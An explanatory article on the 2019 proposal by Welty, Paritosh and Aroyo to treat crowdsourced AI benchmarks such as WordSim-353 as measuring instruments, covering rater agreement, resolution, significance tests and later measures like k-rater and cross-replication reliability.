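# Metrology for AI: Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo on benchmarks as measuring instruments

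## The 2019 proposal to treat benchmarks as measuring instruments

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. In many benchmarks, people rate or label a set of items, and a system scores well if its answers resemble theirs. Metrology is the science of measurement, including how to state the uncertainty of a result. In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Chris Welty, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo, then all at Google Research, applied metrology to benchmarks of this kind. They argued that such a benchmark is a measuring instrument, like a ruler, and that anyone who reports a score on it should also report its precision and the smallest difference it can detect.

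Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo objected that AI researchers very often compare two systems on a crowdsourced dataset (one labelled by many people, usually recruited online) without asking whether the dataset can register a difference of the size they found. Engineers, by contrast, report a length or a mass along with the precision and resolution of the device that measured it. Their test case was WordSim-353, or WS353, a list of 353 English word pairs with human ratings of their similarity. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) hosts a ranking of systems on this dataset, titled *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*. Scores near the top include 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.828, and those further down include 0.706, 0.71 and 0.713. The table has columns for the algorithm, its type, the references and two correlation coefficients, but none for uncertainty.

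The proposal exists in two versions that differ on an important point. *Metrology for AI* is a preprint from November 2019. *A Metrological Framework for Evaluating Crowd-powered Instruments* (2019) is listed on Google's publications site as an HCOMP 2019 paper; HCOMP, a conference on human computation, met in Washington State at the end of October. Google's site names Paritosh as the only author, but Welty and Aroyo very probably contributed to it, since the abstract uses "we" throughout and matches the three-author abstract almost word for word until its last lines. Its status at the conference is also unclear. It is not among the 22 technical papers in the proceedings, as listed in the bibliographic database dblp (*7th HCOMP 2019*) and in the printed table of contents from AAAI (2019), the association that ran the conference. It may have been a poster or demo, since HCOMP accepted those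 too (Crowd Lab, *Two posters/demos accepted for HCOMP 2019*, 2019), but that is a guess.

The two abstracts differ on the result. In the preprint abstract, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo say only that they will use WS353 and some published experiments as an illustration. In the HCOMP abstract, they conclude that "the differences in performance of these systems cannot be measured with this instrument." That conclusion depends on their numerical estimate of how finely WS353 can discriminate, but their general argument that researchers ought to make and publish such an estimate does not.

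### How ratings become a score

Lev Finkelstein and six colleagues introduced WS353 in 2001. Gabrilovich, one of the six, maintains the dataset and reports in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (2002) that the raters had near-native English and scored each pair of words from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very much related or identical). The team then averaged the scores for each pair.

Accounts of who rated which pairs conflict. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, describe a single panel of 13 people who rated all 353 pairs on a scale from 1 to 10. Gabrilovich describes two panels, one of 13 people who rated 153 pairs and one of 16 who rated the other 200. The second account is the better authority because it is the dataset's own documentation, and a survey, *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), gives the same split. The mistake is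 easy to make because the raw files identify raters only by number, from 1 to 13 in one file and from 1 to 16 in the other, and rater 5 in the first file may not be the same person as rater 5 in the second. If someone stacks the files and keeps only the columns they share, the same 13 people appear to have rated everything. This reduces the count from 5,189 ratings to 4,589 and hides that more than half of the averages are based on 16 ratings rather than 13.

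To grade a system, a researcher has it assign a similarity score to every pair, sorts the pairs by that score, and compares the order with the human one. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task* (2016) gives this as the normal method. The comparison uses Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rank orders. If no two pairs tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

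where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's place in one order and its place in the other. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give a value around 0, and exactly opposite orders give −1. Take a toy list of four pairs on which the system swaps the second and third. Two of the differences are 1 and the others 0, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Only the order counts. A system can use any scale it likes.

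The formula treats the human order as given, although that order came from a small group of people who did not agree with one another. The usual measure of their spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. Three ratings of 5, 7 and 9 have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Averages vary less than single ratings. If raters judge independently and the ratings of a pair have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 13 ratings will vary from one panel to the next with a standard deviation of 2/√13, or about 0.55. If 353 pairs were spread evenly over a ten-point scale, they would lie less than 0.03 apart, so a shift of 0.55 would move a pair past nearly twenty others. A new panel therefore changes the human order and a system's rho, even though the system has not changed.

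Inter-rater reliability (IRR) is the agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance. Without the correction, agreement can look misleadingly high. Two people who each mark a random 90% of comments as harmless will still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of IRR, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *SimLex-999* (2014), which introduced a rival word-similarity benchmark, reports a related figure for WS353, an average rank correlation of 0.61 between one rater and another. That figure applies to individual raters. The average of their ratings is considerably more reliable than any one rater's, and Wong and Paritosh later based a separate measure on that fact.

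A significance test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the two systems were equally good. This frequency is the p-value, and researchers call the gap significant when it falls below a threshold, conventionally 5%. Some word-similarity papers included such tests before 2019. But a test can treat the human averages as exact and account only for the limited number of word pairs. It then assesses whether the gap would hold with a different selection of words, but not with a different panel of raters.

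### What the authors brought to it

A 2008 paper by Snow and colleagues helped make crowdsourcing respectable in language research. As Wong and Paritosh recount, it found that averages of several ratings correlate more strongly with expert judgments than single ratings do. The practical lesson was that a cheap crowd could replace expensive experts if enough people rated each item. The paper used expert opinion as the standard for comparison, a role that the metrological proposal would later put in question.

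Paritosh came to the subject through reproducibility. He and his colleagues had gathered millions of human judgments for Freebase, a database of facts about the world. In the social and behavioural sciences, researchers who use people as measuring instruments have to show that other people, given the same task, would produce much the same data. In *Human Computation Must Be Reproducible*, Paritosh (2012) argued that anyone who assigns steps of a computation to humans must do the same. One may also want the results to be valid or useful, he wrote, but without reproducibility nobody can establish either better than chance.

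Aroyo and Welty came to the proposal through their work on human annotation. Welty had earlier been one of the technical leaders of IBM's Watson, the computer that beat the best human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and according to Google Research's *Chris Welty* profile, he is best known for his work on the "continuous nature of truth". In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked the assumption that every item has one correct label. They claimed that truth outside mathematics is relative and has most to do with agreement and consensus. They listed seven "myths" of human annotation, most of which they traced to the ideal of a single truth. Their alternative, crowd truth, is to collect many people's interpretations of the same sentence and keep the spread, because it carries information about how many reasonable readings the sentence allows.

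Metrology offers a way to reconcile these two lines of work, which seem to conflict. Paritosh wanted data that could be reproduced, while Aroyo and Welty wanted people to stop treating disagreement among raters as noise. On the metrological view, a wide spread of ratings is a characteristic of the instrument that researchers should estimate and publish. The spread can itself be reproducible, since a second crowd may split over the same sentence in the same proportions. Researchers therefore don't have to force raters to agree to get respectable data, but they can't report the average without the spread.

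### The properties of an instrument

*Metrology for AI* uses the term crowd-powered instrument for a dataset or procedure that uses many people's judgments to measure something, such as an AI system's performance. The term covers fixed datasets like WS353 as well as arrangements in which people grade each new output of a system as it arrives. WS353 involves two measurements, the second of which depends on the first. People first rate word pairs, which gives an average rating for each pair. The researcher then uses all the averages to measure a system, which gives a rho. Uncertainty in the ratings therefore carries over into the system's score.

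Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo go through the properties metrologists use to describe an instrument, with a metre stick and a micrometer as familiar examples. The procedure is the full description of how to take the measurement. With a metre stick, you line up the zero with one end of the object and read the mark at the other end. For WS353, the procedure includes the instructions to raters, the choice of raters, the scale, the averaging and the calculation of rho. Strictly speaking, changing any of these gives a different instrument.

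The principle is the phenomenon that makes the measurement work. A metre stick works by laying one length beside another. A micrometer uses a screw thread to turn a tiny advance into a rotation large enough to read. The principle behind WS353 is harder to identify, but it must be something like this: people who know English well have a similar enough sense of how words relate that the average of a dozen people's ratings reflects the language and not just those dozen people.

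An indication is the value an instrument gives, before anyone checks whether it is right. The mark on the stick is an indication, and so is a rho of 0.81. The term is useful because a leaderboard score is easily mistaken for a fact about the system alone.

Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Repeatability is precision under unchanged conditions, as when the same person measures the same table with the same stick a minute later. Reproducibility is precision under changed conditions, such as with new raters or after many years. Repeatability is harder to test with human raters than with tables, because a rater who sees a word pair twice may remember the first answer or may have changed their mind. Over longer periods, conditions cannot be kept the same. Wong and Paritosh observe that nobody can recreate the original WS353 conditions after almost twenty years,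 because the population of raters has changed.

WS353 contains a small accidental test of reproducibility. Its first set includes 30 noun pairs from a psychological study that Miller and Charles published in 1991, and the WS353 raters scored them afresh. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* gives the correlation between the old and new scores as 0.95. This is encouraging, because the averages kept nearly the same pattern with different people a decade later. But the test covers fewer than a tenth of the pairs, and a correlation of 0.95 still allows neighbouring pairs to change places in the ranking, which matters when two systems differ by a hundredth.

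Resolution is the smallest difference an instrument can detect. A micrometer that reads to a hundredth of a millimetre can distinguish a wire 0.30 mm thick from one 0.35 mm thick, but a metre stick with millimetre marks cannot. The metre stick is still the better tool for measuring a table, but it is a mistake to use it to decide which wire is thicker.

This mistake is easier to make with a benchmark than with a metre stick, because the stick's markings show how finely it can measure, while a correlation can be calculated to any number of decimals. If a system ranked all 353 pairs in exactly the human order and then swapped two neighbours, its rho would fall by less than a millionth under the formula above. The formula can therefore register almost any change in a system's output, and the limit on precision comes from the raters. If a new panel of equally qualified people would change a system's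 rho by several hundredths, a lead of one hundredth is weak evidence that one system is better. However, a new panel may raise or lower both systems' scores together, making the gap between them steadier than either score. The gap should therefore be compared with how much the gap itself varies between panels.

### True value, accuracy and validity

Accuracy is the property people ask about first, and the one Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo find hardest to deal with. In metrology, accuracy is the closeness of a measured value to the true value, which they hold is unknowable. Metrologists say the same about lengths, because every instrument has some error and can only be checked against another instrument with errors of its own. A metre stick can still be trusted because a chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty, connects it to an agreed definition of the metre.

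The similarity of two words has no such definition. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task* gives the example of "singer" and "microphone". One person gives the pair a high score because the two go together, and another gives it a low score because a singer is a person and a microphone is a piece of equipment. Neither has misread anything, and on the view that Aroyo and Welty defended in 2015, there is no fact beyond the readings of competent people that either could have missed.

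In practice, researchers take the crowd's majority vote on each item as the correct answer and report how often a rater or system matches it as accuracy. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo call this "not metrologically valid", because the majority vote is itself an indication from an instrument whose precision nobody has stated. Suppose 13 people judge whether a comment is insulting and split seven to six. If one of the seven had voted the other way, the answer treated as correct would have changed, and so would every system's accuracy score. Such a score measures how far a rater or system agrees with one particular panel, which is useful to know but closer to precision than to accuracy. Likewise, when the reference is a panel of experts, as in the comparison by Snow and colleagues, the crowd's match with the experts is agreement between two instruments.

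How well this argument applies depends on the task. Some human labels can be checked independently. If people guess from a scan whether a tumour is malignant, a laboratory can examine the tissue, so it makes sense to speak of the guesses' accuracy, allowing for the laboratory's own mistakes. Metrologists also routinely use reference values they know to be imperfect and account for the uncertainty in their results. A majority vote with a stated margin of error could be used in the same way. The objection applies fully when the reference has no stated uncertainty and reasonable people differ on the question, as they do on word similarity and much of what companies now ask human raters about chatbots.

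Without accuracy, the framework needs another way to describe an instrument that is consistent but wrong. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo borrow the concept of validity from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits such as intelligence and personality. Validity is the extent to which a score represents what it is meant to represent. Psychologists cannot compare an intelligence test with a sample of pure intelligence either, so they look for evidence of validity outside the ratings, for instance in whether the instructions asked for the right thing or whether scores correlate with other things they should correlate with.

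WS353 shows why a benchmark needs the separate concept. It is named for similarity, but its raters were told to score relatedness, so a pair like singer and microphone can correctly score high. Adding raters would make that average more stable but not a better measure of similarity. Other researchers had noticed the problem well before 2019. One group split the collection into a similarity part and a relatedness part, and *SimLex-999* came with instructions that explained the difference. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task* describes another symptom: on most such datasets, the best systems already agreed with the human averages about as well as human raters agreed with one another, although a quick look at the systems' output suggested that they were still worse than people at judging similarity.

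## The WordSim-353 experiment and its later correction

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo chose WS353 for their trial partly because its creators had released the individual ratings and the task description. In *Metrology for AI*, they estimated the dataset's repeatability, reproducibility and resolution, then concluded that it could not distinguish four published systems from one another. Three years later, Paritosh co-wrote a paper that undermines much of the argument for that conclusion.

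### Measuring the ratings

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo called WS353 "a low precision instrument". To assess its repeatability, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha on the original ratings and got 0.59, just under the 0.6 that they describe as the standard threshold for publishable data in linguistics. They also calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each word pair, which averaged 1.7 points on the ten-point scale and was between 1.16 and 2.24 for about two thirds of the pairs. Raters agreed most about pairs at the ends of the scale, because an average near 0 or 10 leaves little room for disagreement. They could disagree widely about pairs in the middle. "Precedent" and "antecedent", for example, had an average of 6.04, but some raters gave the pair 9.5 and others 0.

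To test reproducibility, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo collected new ratings of all 353 pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept the original guidelines and again took 13 ratings per pair, this time from a pool of 50 people. The new averages had a Spearman's rho of 0.87 with the old ones. The new raters disagreed more, with an average standard deviation of 2.06, and often about different pairs. The correlation between the old and new standard deviations was only 0.26. This is partly due to noise, because a standard deviation estimated from 13 ratings is typically off by about a fifth. Still, the result suggests that a second crowd may not reproduce the first crowd's disagreements even when it reproduces the averages.

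Some averages barely moved, such as the one for "situation" and "conclusion", which went from 4.81 to 4.80. The average for "Arafat" and "peace" changed most, falling from 6.73 to 1.19. For "Maradona" and "football", the standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 3.56, presumably because some of the new raters did not know the Argentine footballer. Many of the pairs that changed most contained names, while the only names among the 50 most stable pairs were "Harvard" and "Yale". A second re-rating had a somewhat lower alpha, 0.52.

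The team used a different task to measure resolution. They drew 200 comparisons from WS353, each between two word pairs, and spread them evenly by the difference between the pairs' average ratings. Thirteen raters judged each comparison, either choosing the more similar pair or calling the two equally similar. "Computer" and "keyboard" differ from "planet" and "sun" by 0.4 points in WS353, and 80% of raters called the two pairs equally similar. "Baseball" and "season" are 3.09 points above "media" and "gain", and 92% of raters agreed that the first pair was more similar. The team then raised the minimum difference until the new judgments agreed with the WS353 averages 95% of the time, which happened at 1.8 points. The figure for the first re-rating was almost the same, 1.85, despite the wider spread of ratings.

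That figure applies to individual word pairs. If two averages are one point apart, we can't assume that people would notice the difference. The figure doesn't apply to a system's rho, which depends on hundreds of pairs, so errors in individual averages partly cancel out. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo acknowledged that it was not immediately clear how to use the resolution.

### Comparing four systems

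The four systems came from *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints* (Halawi, Dror and colleagues, 2012). ESA (Explicit Semantic Analysis) draws on large bodies of human knowledge such as Wikipedia. TSA (Temporal Semantic Analysis) adds information about how often people used each word over time, for instance in a century of *New York Times* articles. CLEAR, the new method, learns from which words appear near each other in sentences and pulls known synonyms together. CLEAR+TSA is a weighted combination of the predictions from CLEAR and TSA.

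*Metrology for AI* reports each system's rho on the original averages and on both re-ratings. The last column below gives the difference between the best and worst systems.

| Ratings | ESA | TSA | CLEAR | CLEAR+TSA | CLEAR+TSA minus ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WS353 | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 | 0.102 |
| First re-rating | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.748 | 0.105 |
| Second re-rating | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.670 | 0.107 |

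Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo present the first row as the originally reported scores, but only CLEAR's score matches what was published. Halawi and colleagues published 0.75 for ESA, 0.80 for TSA and 0.850 for CLEAR+TSA, and ACL's ranking has 0.748 for ESA. Welty's team had the systems' predictions and may have recalculated the scores on a slightly different list of pairs. Elsewhere they count 61,425 distances between word pairs, which is the number for 351 pairs, not 353.

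Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo scored each system against one rater at a time to find out whether WS353 could distinguish between the systems. ESA's rho ranged from 0.263 to 0.632 depending on the rater, averaging 0.498. CLEAR+TSA's ranged from 0.293 to 0.703, averaging 0.562. They then ran a t-test on each pair of systems. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the difference chance would typically produce, so a larger t is stronger evidence of a real difference. The six p-values lay between 0.19 and 0.72, far above the usual 5% threshold.

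### Is the ranking "nearly meaningless"?

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo found that 95% of the word pairs in the human ranking were statistically equivalent to the nearest 10% of their neighbours. They argued that this made the rank "nearly meaningless" and any system's improvement over another "statistically accidental".

The finding is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Ten per cent of the list is about 35 pairs. If a new panel moved every pair by 35 places, each squared difference in rank would be 1,225, and rho between the old and new orders would be 1 − 6 × 1,225 / (353² − 1), or about 0.94. A ranking that is unreliable for neighbouring pairs can therefore still reliably separate the top, middle and bottom of the list.

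Wong and Paritosh reached a similar figure in 2022 by asking how reliable the averages are. Researchers who use WS353 as a benchmark compare systems with the average ratings, so the reliability of one person's rating is the wrong quantity to report. They proposed k-rater reliability (kRR), the chance-corrected agreement between one set of k-person averages and another. When the ratings are numbers and researchers average them, the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts kRR from the reliability r of a single rating:

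kRR = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For WS353, r is 0.59 and k is 13, so kRR is 13 × 0.59 / (1 + 12 × 0.59) = 7.67 / 8.08, or 0.95.

The formula works because averaging reduces disagreement between raters without reducing the differences between word pairs. If the total variance of single ratings is 100 units, a reliability of 0.59 means that 59 units come from differences between word pairs and 41 from disagreement between raters. Averaging 13 independent ratings leaves the 59 units unchanged but divides the 41 by 13, to about 3. Differences between pairs then account for 59 of the remaining 62 units, or 95%. For the 200 pairs that had 16 raters, the same calculation gives 0.96.

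Wong and Paritosh checked this in two other ways. They simulated new panels by repeatedly drawing ratings at random from the original ones, which gave 0.953. They also compared the two Mechanical Turk re-ratings, using data shared by Aroyo and Welty, and found agreement of 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for 13-person averages. They mistakenly believed that one panel of 13 had rated every pair, but this matters little here because they got the same estimates from a model that treats raters as interchangeable.

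So the same ratings can have an alpha of 0.59 and still yield a dependable ranking. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both alpha and kRR, because alpha describes the labelling process and kRR describes the data that people use. With a kRR of 0.95, we can't dismiss every difference between systems by saying that the human order is arbitrary, but a difference of 0.01 between two systems still may not be real.

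### Rechecking the significance test

The t-tests have a separate problem. The recalculation that follows does not come from any of the papers, and it uses only the summary figures in *Metrology for AI*. CLEAR+TSA's average per-rater rho was 0.064 higher than ESA's, and the standard deviations across raters were 0.125 and 0.108. An unpaired t-test, which is meant for two separate groups of raters, gives

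t = 0.064 / √((0.125² + 0.108²) / 12) = 1.34.

This is the published value, and the same formula reproduces the other five to within rounding. But both systems are scored against the same ratings. Every system will probably have a low rho against a rater with unusual opinions, and this shared variation should not add to the uncertainty about the difference between systems. A paired test removes it by taking the difference between the two systems' scores for each rater.

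The result of a paired test depends on how strongly the systems' scores correlate across raters, which Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo did not report. The correlation is probably strong, since all four systems had similar lowest and highest scores. If it were 0.8 between CLEAR+TSA and ESA, t would be about 2.9 and the p-value about 0.01. Any correlation above roughly 0.63 would bring the p-value under 5%. If the correlation were 0.8 for every pair, the other five differences would still not be significant, so a paired test would support the claim that CLEAR+TSA beats ESA, but not the claim that each system beats the one below it.

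Neither version is ideal, because both score each system against individual raters, while the benchmark uses average ratings, which are steadier. Some of the 13 "raters" may also combine two people's ratings, because Gabrilovich used the same ID numbers for both panels.

The choice of words is a further source of uncertainty, and neither t-test covers it. Halawi and colleagues had addressed it in 2012 by converting each correlation r on n word pairs to

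z = √((n − 3) / 1.06) × ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard deviation of about 1 when the selection of words varies. They found that CLEAR's lead over ESA on WS353 was significant and its lead over TSA was not. Applying the formula to the 2019 scores, and treating each score as independent, puts CLEAR+TSA about 3.5 standard deviations above ESA, for a p-value below 0.001. No system is significantly ahead of the next one down. The large difference again holds up and the small ones do not.

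Treating the scores as independent is cautious, because both systems are tested on the same word pairs. Steiger's test (1980) accounts for this by including the correlation between the two systems' predictions. In *Mined Semantic Analysis*, Shalaby and Zadrozny (2015) used it to compare their own system, which scored 0.73 on WS353, with Word2Vec, which scored 0.71, and got a p-value of 0.218. They proposed counting a system as state of the art if no rival scores significantly higher, even if some score higher.

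Steiger's test needs each system's individual predictions, which researchers often do not publish. In 2015, Rastogi and colleagues got around this by calculating a minimum required difference for each dataset, as Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues explain in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016). If two systems' rankings correlate below a stated level and their scores differ by less than the minimum, the difference cannot be significant. *Representation Learning for Words and Entities* (2019) describes the same method and criticizes researchers for neglecting such tests even on small datasets. So before the metrological proposal, there was already good reason to suspect that small leads on WS353 meant little.

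### Errors in the 2019 analysis

One table in *Metrology for AI* should show how well the original averages and the two re-ratings correlate with one another, but it repeats the scores of ESA, TSA and CLEAR under the names of the three collections. The mistake shows in the first cell, which gives WS353 a correlation of 0.739 with itself. The caption calls the correlations surprisingly low, but they are between systems and people. The text gives the correct correlation between the original and the first re-rating, 0.87.

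Of the 61,425 distances between word pairs, 33,359 (54%) exceed 1.8 points, but Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo describe this as less than half in their discussion of resolution. This arithmetic error makes WS353 look slightly coarser than their data imply.

They also tried to apply the resolution to the four systems. They correlated the distances between word pairs in WS353 with the corresponding distances in each system's predictions, then discarded the smaller WS353 distances and repeated the calculation. If the systems differed only on distinctions too fine for WS353, their scores should have moved closer together, but they did not. CLEAR scored 0.742 and ESA 0.506 with every distance included, and 0.816 and 0.553 with only distances above 1.8 points, so the difference grew from 0.236 to 0.263. The difference between CLEAR+TSA and ESA stayed at about 0.145.

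Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo reported that the result contradicted their expectation, but because CLEAR now scored better than CLEAR+TSA, they still took it as further evidence that WS353 could not measure the differences. However, they had also switched from comparing ranks to comparing distances, and a system can be better at one than the other. The experiment also lacks the high statistical power that they attribute to its tens of thousands of distances. All the distances come from about 350 averages, each of which affects hundreds of them, so they are far from independent.

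### Changes between collections

The re-ratings still provide good evidence against comparing scores from different collections. CLEAR+TSA, the best of the four systems, scored 0.670 on the second re-rating, below the 0.739 that ESA, the worst, scored on the original. If someone tested ESA on the original ratings and CLEAR+TSA on the second re-rating, ESA would appear to be better. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo thought this cast some doubt on the ranking of the systems, but the ranking was the same in all three collections, and the difference between best and worst hardly changed. CLEAR's lead over TSA was less stable, shrinking from 0.026 to 0.009 and then 0.007.

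The averages are too reliable for random disagreement among raters to explain the fall in scores. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, found that the original panels' averages had a rho of 0.87 with the first Mechanical Turk re-rating and 0.84 with the second, while the two re-ratings had a rho of 0.95 with each other.

Tuning may explain part of the fall. Faruqui and colleagues note that word-similarity datasets have no separate portion for adjusting a system, so researchers adjust it on the test itself. Halawi and colleagues chose some of CLEAR's settings based on its results on WS353 and two other datasets. But tuning cannot explain why all four systems scored lower on the second re-rating than on the first, since neither re-rating existed when researchers built the systems. None of the papers explains that second drop.

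For some word pairs, the passage of time probably explains the change in scores. Inel and colleagues report that "Arafat" and "peace" scored very low in both re-ratings, as did "Maradona" and "football", so the changes were not peculiar to one crowd. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died in 2004. Place may matter too, since the dataset's maintainer was at the Technion in Israel, and if the original raters also lived there, Arafat and the peace process would have been in their daily news. *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, a collection of datasets by Kliegr and Zamazal, includes another crowdsourced re-rating under the original guidelines, described in a 2018 article, which could help show how much such changes depend on the particular crowd. A system that gives "Arafat" and "peace" a low score, as more recent raters did,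 now loses points on the original WS353.

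## Repeating the ratings and deciding how many to collect, 2021 to 2026

Every system's score on WS353 fell when new people rated the same words. Inter-rater reliability can't detect a change like this, because it compares raters only with others in the same collection. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) introduced a measure that compares raters from two collections. From 2023, Welty and several collaborators studied how many items and ratings a benchmark needs to show that one system is better than another.

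### Agreement between two collections

The usual IRR threshold of 0.6 comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo argue that it suited a time when two graduate students would label a balanced sample under detailed guidelines. Crowd workers differ more in culture and training, and they often judge subjective matters. When they judge whether online comments are toxic, IRR is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Many datasets are also lopsided. If almost every item deserves the same label, raters will agree on most items by chance. IRR corrects for chance agreement, so a few disagreements are enough to make it low. Wong and colleagues partly blame the rigid threshold for a decline in reporting IRR. The creators of ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, never reported it, and neither did the creators of Freebase, who included Paritosh.

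Their alternative is to have people rate the same items again with one condition changed, such as the raters or the instructions, and to use the second collection as the point of comparison. Cross-replication reliability (xRR) has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha:

xRR = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

To find the observed disagreement, a researcher pairs each rating in one collection with each rating of the same item in the other. For yes/no labels, a pair counts as 1 if the two ratings differ and 0 if they match. If both raters in the first collection say yes and the two in the second disagree with each other, two of the four pairs differ and the disagreement on that item is 0.5. For numerical ratings, each pair counts as the squared difference between its ratings. To find the expected disagreement, the researcher pairs ratings across the collections regardless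 of item.

Raters who disagree among themselves can't agree closely with outsiders either. If someone perfectly repeats an experiment that has an IRR of 0.2, the xRR will also be 0.2. To measure how similar two collections are, Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the square root of the product of the two IRRs:

normalised xRR = xRR / √(IRR₁ × IRR₂).

They adapted this from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The result approximates the correlation the two sets of average ratings would have without rater noise.

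Wong and colleagues tried the measure on short videos of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or said they were unsure. The dataset has nearly four million yes/no judgments on 38,499 videos, with at most two raters per video in each city.

| Emotion | Cities compared | IRR in each city | xRR | Normalised xRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
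| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

For sadness, raters agreed with people in the other city almost as well as with people in their own. For contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed well within each city but not at all between the two. Mexico City and Budapest had a normalised xRR of 0.85 for contentment, so Kuala Lumpur was the exception. Raters there evidently shared their own idea of what contentment looks like.

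The full results support a stronger case against the 0.6 threshold than the one Wong and colleagues make. There are 93 IRR values, 31 for each city, counting the "unsure" option. Only 12 exceed 0.6, all from Kuala Lumpur. Two of these are for contentment and contemplation, on which raters in Kuala Lumpur had almost no agreement with raters in either of the other cities. The threshold would therefore accept two of the least reproducible sets of labels and reject the sadness labels from Mexico City and Budapest.

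The normalised figure is unreliable when IRR is very low. Mexico City's IRR for the emotion "shame" was 0.02, which made the divisor so small that the city's normalised xRR with Kuala Lumpur was 2.31, an impossible value for a correlation. Wong and colleagues left confidence intervals for future work. They also attribute differences in IRR between cities entirely to the raters, although the cities did not rate exactly the same videos. Kuala Lumpur's raters covered 13,422 videos and Budapest's covered 27,666. The difference in videos affects xRR less, because only videos that both cities rated contribute to the observed disagreement.

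Repeating a whole dataset is expensive, so Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters, such as medical experts, repeat a random part of it. A high normalised xRR would show that the crowd can stand in for the experts. Normalised xRR takes disagreements among the experts into account, whereas an accuracy score treats their answers as correct.

### Nine repeated datasets

Inel and colleagues made a scorecard of five measures: xRR, IRR, the spread of ratings on each item, the number of raters needed for a steady IRR, and the stability of the combined ratings from one collection to the next. They filled it in for nine datasets, each collected three to five times.

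In five of the datasets, raters watched news videos and chose the relevant people, places, organisations or events from a list. IRR was only 0.25 to 0.44, which fails the 0.6 test. But the share of raters who chose each item had a Spearman's rho of at least 0.85 between collections, and xRR was close to IRR. A new group of raters therefore disagreed about as much as the old one and reached nearly the same overall result. The facial-expression data also failed the 0.6 test, and had low stability between collections. Inel and colleagues added a fourth collection, from an international pool of raters, which had the lowest agreement of all.

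The scorecard's estimates of how many raters a task needs are harder to interpret. Inel and colleagues drew random groups of raters and looked for the group size at which IRR varied by no more than about 0.01 between draws. This took 6 raters for the largest news-video dataset, which has 969 items, and 14 for the smallest, which has 59. It took about 90 for each of two text datasets with only 20 items, even though one of these, a set of tweets about disasters, had the highest agreement of the nine datasets. An IRR calculated from 20 items is bound to be unstable, so the estimates probably depend more on the number of items than on the difficulty of the task, and the two numbers, raters and items, have to be chosen together.

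### Simulating a larger benchmark

Collecting hundreds of ratings for thousands of items just to learn how many are enough would be too expensive. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) used simulated ratings instead in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. As later papers describe the method, their program gives each item an average and a spread, then generates simulated ratings from a human panel and answers from two systems, A and B. A's answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings, while B's deviate slightly from it. The program also mixes the two systems' answers and draws from the mixture to find out what chance alone would produce. Because A is better by design, researchers can check which ways of calculating a p-value come closest to the right conclusion.

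Welty and Flip Korn of Google wrote three further papers with Christopher Homan and Deepak Pandita of Rochester Institute of Technology. They look for the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K) that would reveal a given difference between A and B. This amounts to finding the benchmark's resolution for systems, which the 2019 experiment had measured only for word pairs.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024, revised 2026), Homan, Korn and colleagues fitted the simulation to real datasets with ratings on a scale, including one of social media comments rated for toxicity. They estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which creates many new datasets by drawing at random from an existing one, with repeats allowed. Researchers usually average the ratings for each item and then redraw only the items. Homan and colleagues redrew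 the items and then each item's ratings. In their experiments, this method needed less data than standard tests to detect the difference between A and B 90% of the time.

With 1,000 items, a significant result under mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's answer and the average human rating, still required at least 25 raters per item. That is 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets have. For a fixed total, having fewer items and more raters per item helped, up to 100 raters per item.

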